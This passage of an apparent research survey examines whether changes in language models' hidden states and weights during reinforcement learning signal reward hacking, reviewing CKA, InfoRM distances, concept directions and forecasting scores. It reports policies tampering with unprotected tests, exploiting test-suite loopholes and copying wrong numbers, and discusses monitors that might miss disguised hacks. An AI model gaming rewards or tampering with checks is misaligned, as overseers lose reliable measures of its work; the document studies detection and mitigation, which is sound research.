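| Granite-3.3 | 0.63 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.78 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Reinforcement learning barely changed CKA, although the share of problems solved rose by more than 20 percentage points for two of the models. CKA was at least as high on encyclopedia articles and web pages. Using only 200 texts inflates CKA, but the mid-training scores show a large change would still have been visible.

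The weights also changed little. In Granite-3.3, reinforcement learning changed only about 5 per cent of the parameters by more than 1 per cent, and the overall change was about 580 times smaller than in mid-training. Most of the change happened in the first 200 to 400 of roughly 1,000 steps, so a researcher tracking a policy's changes should save checkpoints often at the beginning.

Small internal changes can have large effects because a policy writes one token at a time. If a solution has 20 critical steps and the policy gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it solves the problem 36 per cent of the time. Training that raises the accuracy of each step to 98 per cent increases the success rate to 67 per cent.

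These results also limit what the CKA between the reward model and the policy can show. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two matrices, and such angles satisfy the triangle inequality. If the policy's CKA with the starting checkpoint is 0.998 (3.6 degrees) and the checkpoint's CKA with the reward model is 0.90 (25.8 degrees), the angle between the policy and the reward model must be between 22.2 and 29.5 degrees. Their CKA must then be between 0.87 and 0.93, whatever the policy has learned.

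*PRISM*'s rewards came from checking answers, so a policy trained against a reward model might move further. The policies also had not written the texts themselves.

### What CKA misses

Other measures do detect changes from reinforcement learning. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models before and after training for reasoning, using one row per token. CKA stayed high for a model that had gone through an unusually long run of reinforcement learning with checkable answers. It dropped for another model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions.

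The researchers also listed each token's nearest neighbours in each version of a model and divided the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Neighbours per token | Overlap after reinforcement learning | Overlap after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| 50 | 0.577 | 0.132 |

An overlap of 0.484 means that about six or seven of a token's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. Reinforcement learning kept the overall arrangement of the tokens but rearranged many of them locally. The comparison with fine-tuning is less controlled because the two models also differed in how much training they received.

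Chan and colleagues also checked whether individual neurons still matched. They used orthogonal Procrustes to find the best-fitting rotation and scored it from 0 (it mixes all the neurons evenly) to 1 (each neuron corresponds to just one other). Six models with other reinforcement learning recipes scored between 0.44 and 0.99, including 0.63 for one trained on chat. The model with the long run scored only 0.16, close to the 0.11 for supervised fine-tuning. That score does not support the paper's description of the long run's rotation as nearly one-to-one. Subtracting a checkpoint's hidden states from a policy's is therefore risky after a long run.

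The information that a simple readout can extract from the hidden states seems to change less. A linear classifier trained to recognise news topics in one version of a model transferred better to the other version after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Text-search models built from four reinforcement-trained models performed almost the same as those built from the originals, with average differences of at most 0.7 points on three benchmarks.

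A third option is to compare each text's hidden state before and after training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) takes the cosine between the two states and describes this as complementary to CKA. If training adds the same vector to every hidden state, CKA stays at exactly 1 because centring removes the vector, but the cosines can change. For example, if the vector is orthogonal to the hidden states and equal to them in length, every cosine falls to 0.71.

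This may explain why Huang and colleagues found large changes where *PRISM* found almost none. They compared the policy's hidden states on the same responses at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240 of training, using cosine similarity without centring. Another difference is that their policy learned from a reward model instead of checkable answers.

### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

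Huang and colleagues designed R2M to use these changes to keep the reward model up to date during training. They based the method on patterns in the hidden states of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, one of the models they trained as a policy. They took 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses from UltraFeedback, averaged each response's hidden states over its tokens, and computed the cosine similarity between every two responses. Responses with the same label were more similar on average than responses with different labels, and the gap widened in deeper layers. In a sample of 300 pairs, responses with more similar hidden states also tended to get closer scores from a reward model.

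The model had not yet trained against that reward model, so it must have learned these distinctions earlier. Because the pairs mixed responses to different prompts, the score differences include each prompt's arbitrary offset, and shared topics may explain part of the correlation.

R2M adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the system saves its last-layer hidden states for every token.
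2. A small attention module, guided by the reward model's final hidden state h, selects information from the policy's hidden states and combines it into a new vector ĥ.
3. The reward head scores (1 − ω)·ĥ + ω·h instead of h alone.
4. After the policy's update, the system refreshes its hidden states and trains the attention module and the reward head. It treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

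The weight ω starts at 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, so the reward model's own hidden state always counts for more than half. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, and the method needs no new human labels. A second loss term favors a wider spread of scores within a group.

On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges whether each answer beats a reference answer, R2M raised the win rate from 26.0 to 31.2 per cent for a Qwen policy and from 30.2 to 38.2 per cent for the LLaMA policy. The answers also became about 8 per cent shorter, so the gain does not come from longer answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent. The next table shows how the LLaMA policy did with other versions of the reward model.

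| Reward model during policy training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.6% |
| Fixed | 30.2% |
| R2M, with random noise in place of the policy's hidden states | 26.4% |
| R2M, without training the new parts | 27.4% |
| Only the reward head updated | 31.8% |
| Extra training on UltraFeedback beforehand | 32.2% |
| R2M | 38.2% |

Updating the head alone gave only 1.6 of the 8 points, and replacing the policy's hidden states with noise made the result worse than with a fixed reward model. The hidden states therefore supplied useful information. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs also supports this. It fell from 72.3 to about 69 per cent when the researchers first added the policy's hidden states, but after training it rose to 77.4 per cent with the Qwen policy and 78.6 per cent with the LLaMA policy.

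It is less clear whether the hidden states had to come from the current policy, because none of these versions used hidden states from the frozen starting checkpoint. That control would show whether R2M works because it follows the policy as it changes or only because it gives the reward model a second language model's representation of the response.

The paper also offers a theorem in support of R2M. It bounds each reward model's average error as follows:

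error with R2M ≤ √(1 − γ) · C + ΔD · L

error of a fixed reward model ≤ C + ΔD · L

Here γ is the average cosine between the combined hidden states and ideal ones, ΔD is how far the policy's responses have shifted since the start of training, and C and L are constants. R2M has a smaller upper bound on its error whenever γ is above zero, but its actual error could still be larger. For example, if the bounds are 0.7 for R2M and 1 for the fixed model, the actual errors could be 0.5 and 0.3. The term for the policy's shift is the same in both bounds, although R2M is meant to cope with that shift.

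For each of 100 prompts, Huang and colleagues also hand-picked eight hacked and eight normal responses from policy training. They then computed cosines between the policy's averaged last-layer hidden states for these responses. The average cosine was 0.67 between two hacked responses, 0.75 between two normal ones and 0.45 between a hacked and a normal one.

These similarities are between responses inside one model, so they do not measure how similar the policy is to the reward model. They show that the policy's hidden states distinguish hacked responses from normal ones. This is not surprising if the hacked responses are full of apologies, and counting apologetic words might separate them equally well. A different approach is to look for outliers in the reward model's own hidden states.

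### Using the reward model's hidden states to train the policy

In *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, Li, Fu and Guo (2026) use the reward model's hidden states to correct its scores before training the policy on them. They assume that if two responses to the same prompt have similar hidden states but very different scores, part of the difference in scores is noise.

For each pair of responses i and j in a group, their method, GraphAE, computes a similarity K_ij by applying the RBF kernel to the reward model's final hidden states, with the median distance between responses in the group as the bandwidth. It then replaces the original scores r with the scores x that minimise

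Σᵢ (x_i − r_i)² + λ · Σ over pairs of K_ij (x_i − x_j)²

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones, and the second pulls the scores of similar responses together. The solution is x = (I + λL)⁻¹r, where L is a matrix built from the similarities. Computing it for eight responses takes less than a millisecond.

Suppose three responses score 4, 1 and 1. The second response's hidden state is a fifth of the median distance from the first's, and the third's is at the median distance from both. With λ = 1, the new scores are 2.60, 1.76 and 1.65. The average is still 2, but the second response now ranks above the third because its hidden state is closer to the first's.

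With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, GraphAE raised a Qwen policy's win rate from 35.9 to 44.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 51.5 to 57.8 per cent on Arena-Hard. A Llama policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 35.5 to 36.0 per cent.

A control experiment shows roughly how noisy these figures are. Li and colleagues moved every score towards its group's average by between 10 and 70 per cent. As the paper defines GRPO, this should have almost no effect, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which shrinks by the same proportion. The Qwen policy's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 still ranged from 34.0 to 36.1 per cent. The Qwen policy's gain from GraphAE is much larger than this variation, but the Llama policy's is not.

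Another experiment compared the two networks' hidden states on the same task. The researchers kept the Qwen policy and GRPO but changed how they measured the similarity between responses. Similarities based on the reward model's hidden states helped most, those based on the policy's hidden states helped moderately, and those based on score differences had little effect. Randomly reassigning the reward model's hidden states among the responses gave worse results than training with the original scores. The reward model's hidden states evidently contained information useful for training that neither its scores nor the policy's hidden states fully captured.

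GraphAE also worked with two other reward models. The gains were larger for models in which the distance between hidden states correlated more strongly with the difference in score. This correlation was 0.87 and 0.86 for two Skywork models and 0.71 for Eurus-RM-7B, which gave the smallest gains. Three models are too few to establish a trend. Some correlation is also inevitable, because the difference in score between two responses is w·(h_i − h_j), so responses with nearly identical hidden states must have nearly identical scores.

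The method can correct an error that affects one response but not its neighbours. If a reward model scores every apologetic response too highly and gives them all similar hidden states, averaging over neighbours will leave their scores too high.

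## Does representational drift signal reward hacking?

A policy's hidden states change whenever it learns something in training, so drift alone doesn't indicate reward hacking. A useful warning sign would be drift that appears when the policy hacks its reward but not when it improves. Researchers have looked for such drift in the hidden states of a reward model as it processes the policy's responses, in the policy's own hidden states, and in the policy's weights.

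The evidence that drift signals reward hacking varies in strength. The weakest is co-occurrence, where a measure of drift is high when the policy hacks, because almost anything that grows during training will correlate with late hacking. Forecasting is stronger because the measure must rise before hacking does and predict future hacking better than the current amount of hacking does. Intervention, which means changing the representation to see whether the policy hacks less, can show that the representation helps cause hacking, but not that its drift would have given a warning.

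### Distance from the starting checkpoint

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model called InfoRM in which hacked responses should stand out. An ordinary reward head reads thousands of numbers, many of which have nothing to do with preference. InfoRM first squeezes them through an information bottleneck, a vector s of only 128 or 256 numbers:

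1. An extra layer converts the last hidden state into a mean and a standard deviation for each number in s.
2. The model draws each number at random from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation.
3. A small network converts s into the score.

The loss is the usual preference loss plus a charge for information:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + β · (KL⁺ + KL⁻)

Each KL term measures how far the distribution of s for one response is from a standard bell curve. A number with mean m and standard deviation t adds a penalty of (m² + t² − 1)/2 − log t. If m is 0 and t is 1 for every response, the penalty is zero and the number carries no information. Training therefore keeps information only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty. Information about length often improves them, so the bottleneck won't necessarily remove all of it. Even so, policies trained on InfoRM wrote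 much shorter answers than those trained on an ordinary reward model.

To measure drift, the researchers ran the starting checkpoint's responses through InfoRM and recorded the average μ and covariance Σ of s. For each response from the trained policy, they then computed the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of its own standard deviation. Suppose the checkpoint's responses have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and hacking moves a response by 5 along the second. The move adds 25 to both the squared Euclidean and the squared Mahalanobis distance. This is easy to miss in the first, which averages 101, but not in the second, which averages 2.

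If s follows a bell curve in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. With 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 only 1 per cent of the time. The researchers flag a response as an outlier if its p-value is below 0.01, and they measure the severity of hacking by the share of responses flagged. For the starting checkpoint, that share should be about 1 per cent. The p-values are only approximate, partly because the researchers discard the checkpoint's most extreme responses before the test, which shrinks Σ and makes other responses look further away.

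The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (two Llamas, a Mistral and a Qwen) and 15 datasets. In place of a gold reward, GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was very repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed from the question. For every model and dataset, the hacked responses were outliers, while the policy's other responses stayed close to the checkpoint's. When a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, its outlier share was low at first and rose sharply later. This is unusually broad evidence that outliers and hacking occur together, but it doesn't establish that the outlier share rises before the answers get worse.

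The results depended on both the distance measure and the reward model. Euclidean and cosine distance failed to separate hacked responses from the rest, even inside InfoRM. Outliers in the hidden states of an ordinary reward model were not reliably hacked responses. A developer therefore can't apply the test to an existing reward model and would have to train InfoRM as well.

The researchers also subtracted the distance from the reward during training, so that the policy maximised r − γD. The table compares InfoRM with an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. It gives the percentage of harmlessness prompts on which GPT-4 preferred each policy's answer, with InfoRM's wins first. The remaining prompts were ties.

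| Policy | InfoRM alone | InfoRM with the distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
| Mistral | 37.6 to 32.9 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 33.9 to 27.1 |
| Llama 3 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 42.1 to 18.8 |

These gains do not prove that the distance specifically tracks hacking, because any penalty on distance from the checkpoint limits change in general. A fairer test compares the distance penalty with a KL penalty, using InfoRM with both. On harmlessness prompts, the distance penalty won by only 4 to 6 points. On helpfulness prompts it won by 34 to 46 points, which suggests that it restricted the policy's improvement less.

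There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose the score is w·s and the preference data determine w only up to some error. The data say least about the weights along directions in which responses rarely vary. With s measured from the checkpoint's average, the lowest score consistent with the data is

w·s − c·D

where c depends on the amount of error. Penalising D therefore makes the policy assume the worst about unfamiliar responses. The proof treats the two responses in a preference pair as independent, which is doubtful because they answer the same prompt.

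Members of the same group found a related signal in the policy's own hidden states. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the energy loss of a layer as the energy of its input minus the energy of its output. If a layer turns (3, −4) into (2, −1), its energy loss is 7 − 3 = 4. They averaged the last layer's energy loss over the tokens of each response.

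Energy loss rose steadily during reinforcement learning in all the models tested, and it was especially high in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. Because ordinary learning also raises energy loss, only an "excessive" increase indicates hacking, and the definition includes no threshold. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, higher energy loss lowers the upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. Lowering that limit does not necessarily make responses less relevant, but the researchers did observe relevance falling.

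Penalising the change helped, as it did with InfoRM. When GPT-4 compared Llama 3 policies on general chat prompts, the energy penalty beat a KL penalty by 51 to 20 per cent and InfoRM by 39 to 25 per cent. Combining the energy penalty with InfoRM beat InfoRM alone by 44 to 22 per cent, so the two measures probably do not capture exactly the same thing.

### Drift towards a concept

A distance measures how far a policy has moved but not what it has moved towards. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, measured movement along directions that represent particular concepts. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and left the tests unprotected, so that a policy could earn the reward by tampering with them.

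In all five random seeds, both models tried to tamper from the first step but mostly failed, switched to honest attempts after about ten steps, and returned to tampering after about 25 steps, this time successfully. Whether and when they returned to tampering depended on how hard it was to earn the reward honestly. On easier problems, Phi never went back to tampering, although Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models went back sooner.

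The concept directions came from 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. None of the sentences were about programming. In one pair, a worker paid by the number of closed support tickets closes them without fixing anything in one sentence and fixes the underlying problem in the other. Each direction is the average difference in hidden states over 60 of the pairs, and it correctly separated the other 20. A response's score for a concept is the projection of its hidden state onto that concept's direction.

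The directions hardly drifted. Wu and Tang recalculated them after training, with and without access to the tests, and both times the cosine with the original direction was at least 0.99. The policy's responses did shift along these directions. The average shortcut score stayed flat when the tests were protected and rose with the rate of tampering when they were not. This score separated tampering from other responses with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. The deception and evaluation-awareness scores followed tampering less closely and less consistently.

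The shortcut score could have risen because the text changed rather than the network, since a response that tampers with tests contains different words from an honest one. The directions barely changed, so the starting checkpoint would probably give the same responses similar scores. The score could still be useful for monitoring, but it would measure a change in the policy's text, which a developer could monitor with a fixed model.

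A classifier can also pick up differences that have little to do with hacking. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three language models, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states and then a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart. When they fine-tuned models on a mix of the two kinds of data, the classifier's scores rose with the share of hacking examples, even though it had not been trained on any mixed models.

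The classifier's labels also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgement of the answers. The F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed hacks and is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixed models. But the classifier had learned to recognise which dataset a model was trained on, and the two datasets may differ in tone or length as well as in hacking. The models also learned by imitating examples, so the experiment does not show how hidden states drift when a policy learns to hack through reinforcement learning.

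The hacking signal was strongest early in the reasoning for Llama and late for Qwen, so a monitor that checked only the start or the end of a response would work better for one model than for the other.

### Warning before the hacking starts

The best evidence that reward hacking can be forecast comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. The gold reward came from a complete suite. A solution counted as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of the proxy tests but less than 10 per cent of the gold tests, so hacks could be identified without using another model as a judge. By the end of training, about 65 per cent of the model's solutions were hacks.

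At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same set of finished solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacked solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4.

This score comes from what the policy wrote when asked, not from its hidden states. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as a hacking rate of at least 25 per cent in two consecutive evaluations. They call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and nearby thresholds gave the same order of events.

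A better test is whether the score helps predict later hacking when the current hacking rate is already known. The researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking by their score and current hacking rate. The table gives each group's average hacking rate 20 steps later.

| PRIME score | Current hacking below 5% | Current hacking in the middle group | Current hacking 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
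| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hardly hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than checkpoints that were already hacking but had a low score. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are very similar, so the checkpoints amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests.

The score also predicted which loophole the policy would use next. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes partway through training, the policy switched to the third, and its answers about that loophole had improved 12 to 17 steps before the switch.

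A policy can have a high PRIME score without currently hacking. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests at step 180, the hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but the score stayed at about 0.73. After they brought back the flawed tests, the policy returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score apparently measures whether the policy has learned how the tests can go wrong. A good code reviewer needs the same knowledge, so a developer who stopped every run with a high score would sometimes stop a harmless one.

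The evidence from hidden states is weaker. At step 200, after hacking had become common, the researchers recorded the policy's hidden states just before it answered each question. For each question, they subtracted the average for poor answers from the average for good ones to get a direction, then projected the hidden states from earlier checkpoints onto that same direction. The three signals appeared at steps 22, 43 and 96, and the corresponding written answers reached their threshold at steps 27, 47 and 103.

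The hidden states therefore changed four to seven steps earlier than the answers. But the directions were calculated at step 200, so nobody monitoring the run at step 22 could have used them, and the forecasts in the table came only from the written answers. Directions from one run might give early warnings in the next, which would be worth testing. That experiment should include a run that uses the complete tests from the beginning, to see whether the same signals appear when a policy simply gets better at judging code.

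### Changing the representation

Beigi and colleagues also removed the three directions from the policy's hidden states. This lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, while adding the three directions raised it. Removing them lowered accuracy on coding problems without a test suite to exploit only from 61 to 59 per cent, whereas removing a direction associated with successful coding lowered it to 44 per cent.

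The directions are therefore involved in hacking, but they also affect other attempts to pass the tests. Removing them led to fewer solutions that passed the proxy tests and some of the gold tests, and more that failed outright. The researchers do not consider removing the directions a clean remedy.

A direction calculated from examples of hacking can also capture something unrelated to hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied 103 long programming sessions by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. They calculated one direction for passages in which the model hacked and another for passages in which it declined to. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, although they represent opposite decisions. Both kinds of passage tend to come just before the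 model acts, so the researchers suspect that the shared part represents finishing a task. If so, a policy that learned to finish sooner might drift along the hacking direction without hacking.

They therefore used the difference between the two directions, scaled to length one. Calling this v, they changed each hidden state during the model's reasoning to

h_new = h − max(0, v·h − τ) · v

which leaves a hidden state alone unless its projection onto v exceeds a threshold τ. This reduced hacking without a comparable loss of capability, and directions from programming also worked on tasks in ordinary language. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the experiment shows what the direction does in a finished model, not how the model drifted during training.

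The most direct evidence about drift comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*. A language model also predicts the tokens of its prompt, though these predictions are normally unused. The paper uses a KL penalty to keep them close to the reference model's predictions, instead of the usual KL penalty, which covers only the response. On three tasks, standard training led to hacking rates of up to 100 per cent, while the prompt penalty kept them under 3 per cent and matched or improved true accuracy.

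Both models read the same prompt, so any difference between their predictions must come from the networks. The penalty constrains hidden states only indirectly, but further experiments also linked hacking to the prompt representations. Steering the policy's activations on the prompt gave a better balance of hacking and accuracy than steering them on the response, and swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking or reduce it. At least some of the change that leads to hacking therefore occurs in how the policy processes a task, before it writes anything.

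Wu and Tang used their shortcut score to change the reward. For each response, they computed z, the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeded its group's average. If z was positive, they replaced the reward r with

r · (1 − α · σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function from the preference loss. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowered Phi's hacking rate from 84.0 to 24.9 per cent, and the formula suggests why. Successful tampering earned 3.5 points. With α = 1 and z = 1, it still earned 0.94, more than the 0.5 for an honest program that runs but fails the tests. With α = 2, every response with an above-average shortcut score gets a negative reward, so the method punishes such responses instead of merely discounting them.

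Without the penalty, Phi tampered with the tests 99.9 per cent of the time when it had access to them, and solved only 1.2 per cent of problems when it did not. With the penalty, it solved 12.0 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent after training with protected tests. The results for Llama were similar.

The paper says that the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but all responses to one prompt share that token, so they would have the same score and the penalty would never apply. The score presumably comes from a token in the response instead. A measure used as a training target may also lose its meaning, because a policy can learn to change the measure without changing its behaviour.

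### Drift in the weights

Drift also appears in the weights, and measuring it there requires no choice of test responses. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with and without a loophole in the prompts. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the initial weights from the weights at step t:

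ΔW_t = W_t − W_0

They then used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size, to find the direction in which the update most changes the layer's output. They compared the directions at steps 20 and 80 using canonical correlation, which, with one direction per checkpoint, is the absolute value of the cosine between them.

The average cosine was about 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.6 in the hacking run (angles of about 37 and 53 degrees). In some parts of the hacking model, the cosine for the least consistent layer was below 0.1. Using the five largest components instead of only the largest gave slightly lower values but a similar gap between the runs.

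This result cannot show that the rotation is an early warning of reward hacking. The proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so hacking began between the two checkpoints. The weights may have rotated before the hacking began or because of it. A policy that learned a harmless new skill after step 20 might show the same rotation. The study also covers only one model and one kind of task.

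The researchers also tried to prevent the rotation. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions of the weight update. During reinforcement learning, they projected every gradient onto those directions, emphasizing the larger ones. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Highest | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
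| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection onto 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The difference after two epochs is large, but the projection may have worked for more than one reason. It removes most of each gradient, and slower learning would delay hacking no matter which directions were kept. It also uses clean examples that the other methods did not have. Projecting onto the same number of random directions would test the first explanation, and giving every method the same clean examples would test the second.

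### Harmless drift and visible hacks

Ordinary learning can cause a lot of drift. In an informal experiment, a researcher used an accurate reward to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic. Its accuracy rose from 69 to 84 per cent. The weights changed by only about 0.03 per cent, but the last layer's activations on the same texts changed by about 25 per cent. Random weight changes of the same size moved the deeper activations about a hundredth as much.

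The change was also concentrated, with a single direction accounting for 40 to 50 per cent of it in the early and middle layers. A monitor that flagged large drift, or drift along a few directions, would therefore have raised a false alarm. CKA has the opposite problem, since in *PRISM* it barely changed while the policies improved greatly.

The same researcher then added a flaw to the reward, so that the policy could score by copying a wrong number from the prompt. Within about five training steps, the policy did nothing else. A linear classifier on the hidden states detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but a line of ordinary code that checked whether the answer matched that number was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98.

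A classifier would be more useful for detecting a hack that looks like honest work. The researcher tried to produce such a hack by requiring the policy to show its steps before it could benefit from the flaw. The policy learned to do the arithmetic instead of faking the steps, and its accuracy rose from 78 to 91 per cent. Reinforcement learning can only reward a hack that the policy occasionally tries, and this policy never produced the disguised version. A larger model might produce it, and a single run of a very small one does not rule that out.

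Before the policy began its response, the classifier did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.565. This can be consistent with the finding that changes in prompt activations lead to hacking, because the classifier had to predict which responses from one trained policy would be hacks, and all responses to a prompt start from the same activations. The classifier could not detect a change that made the policy more likely to hack on every prompt, but a comparison with the starting checkpoint could.

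Other studies also suggest that reading the text may be enough. Wu and Tang compared their penalty, which uses a shortcut score based on hidden states, with one based on a language model that read each response and judged whether it exploited the tests. The judge reduced hacking to 31.6 per cent for Phi and 23.6 per cent for Llama, compared with 24.9 and 15.1 per cent for the shortcut score. The shortcut score did better, but the judge achieved most of the improvement without using hidden states.

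In the InfoRM and energy loss experiments, GPT-4 labeled which responses were hacks from the text alone. Those experiments can show that an internal measure matches a careful reader's judgment, perhaps at lower cost, but not that it finds hacks a reader would miss. The same is true of R2M, where people picked the hacked responses by hand.

### Why narrow measures work better

The more successful measures track distance from a fixed point or position along a fixed direction. A global similarity score such as CKA instead measures how much the overall arrangement of the responses has changed, and hacking may hardly affect that arrangement.

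CKA can become less sensitive to hacking as it spreads. If hacking adds the same vector to the hidden state of every hacked response, CKA may fall when half of the responses are hacks. Once all of them are, centring removes the shift. A projection onto a fixed direction would then be at its highest, and so would the distance from the starting checkpoint's average.

High-variance directions such as topic dominate CKA, whereas Mahalanobis distance can detect a small shift along a direction that normally varies little. This sensitivity helps only if the low-variance directions are relevant to reward hacking, which may be why Mahalanobis distance worked on InfoRM's short vector but not on an ordinary reward model. An ordinary reward model's representation has thousands of directions, so many responses will be unusual in some harmless way.

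A concept direction avoids this by ignoring everything except one concept, which someone has to choose correctly. The direction need not be derived from examples of the hack. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction came from sentences about topics such as support tickets and still detected tampering with programming tests, and Meek and colleagues' directions transferred from programming to other tasks. This is some evidence that a direction can detect hacks that nobody has labelled.

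However, those sentences described people deliberately gaming a measurement, which is close to what the policies did. A policy that instead drifts into longer or more apologetic answers may have no internal representation of doing anything improper, so its shortcut score could stay flat while its answers got worse.
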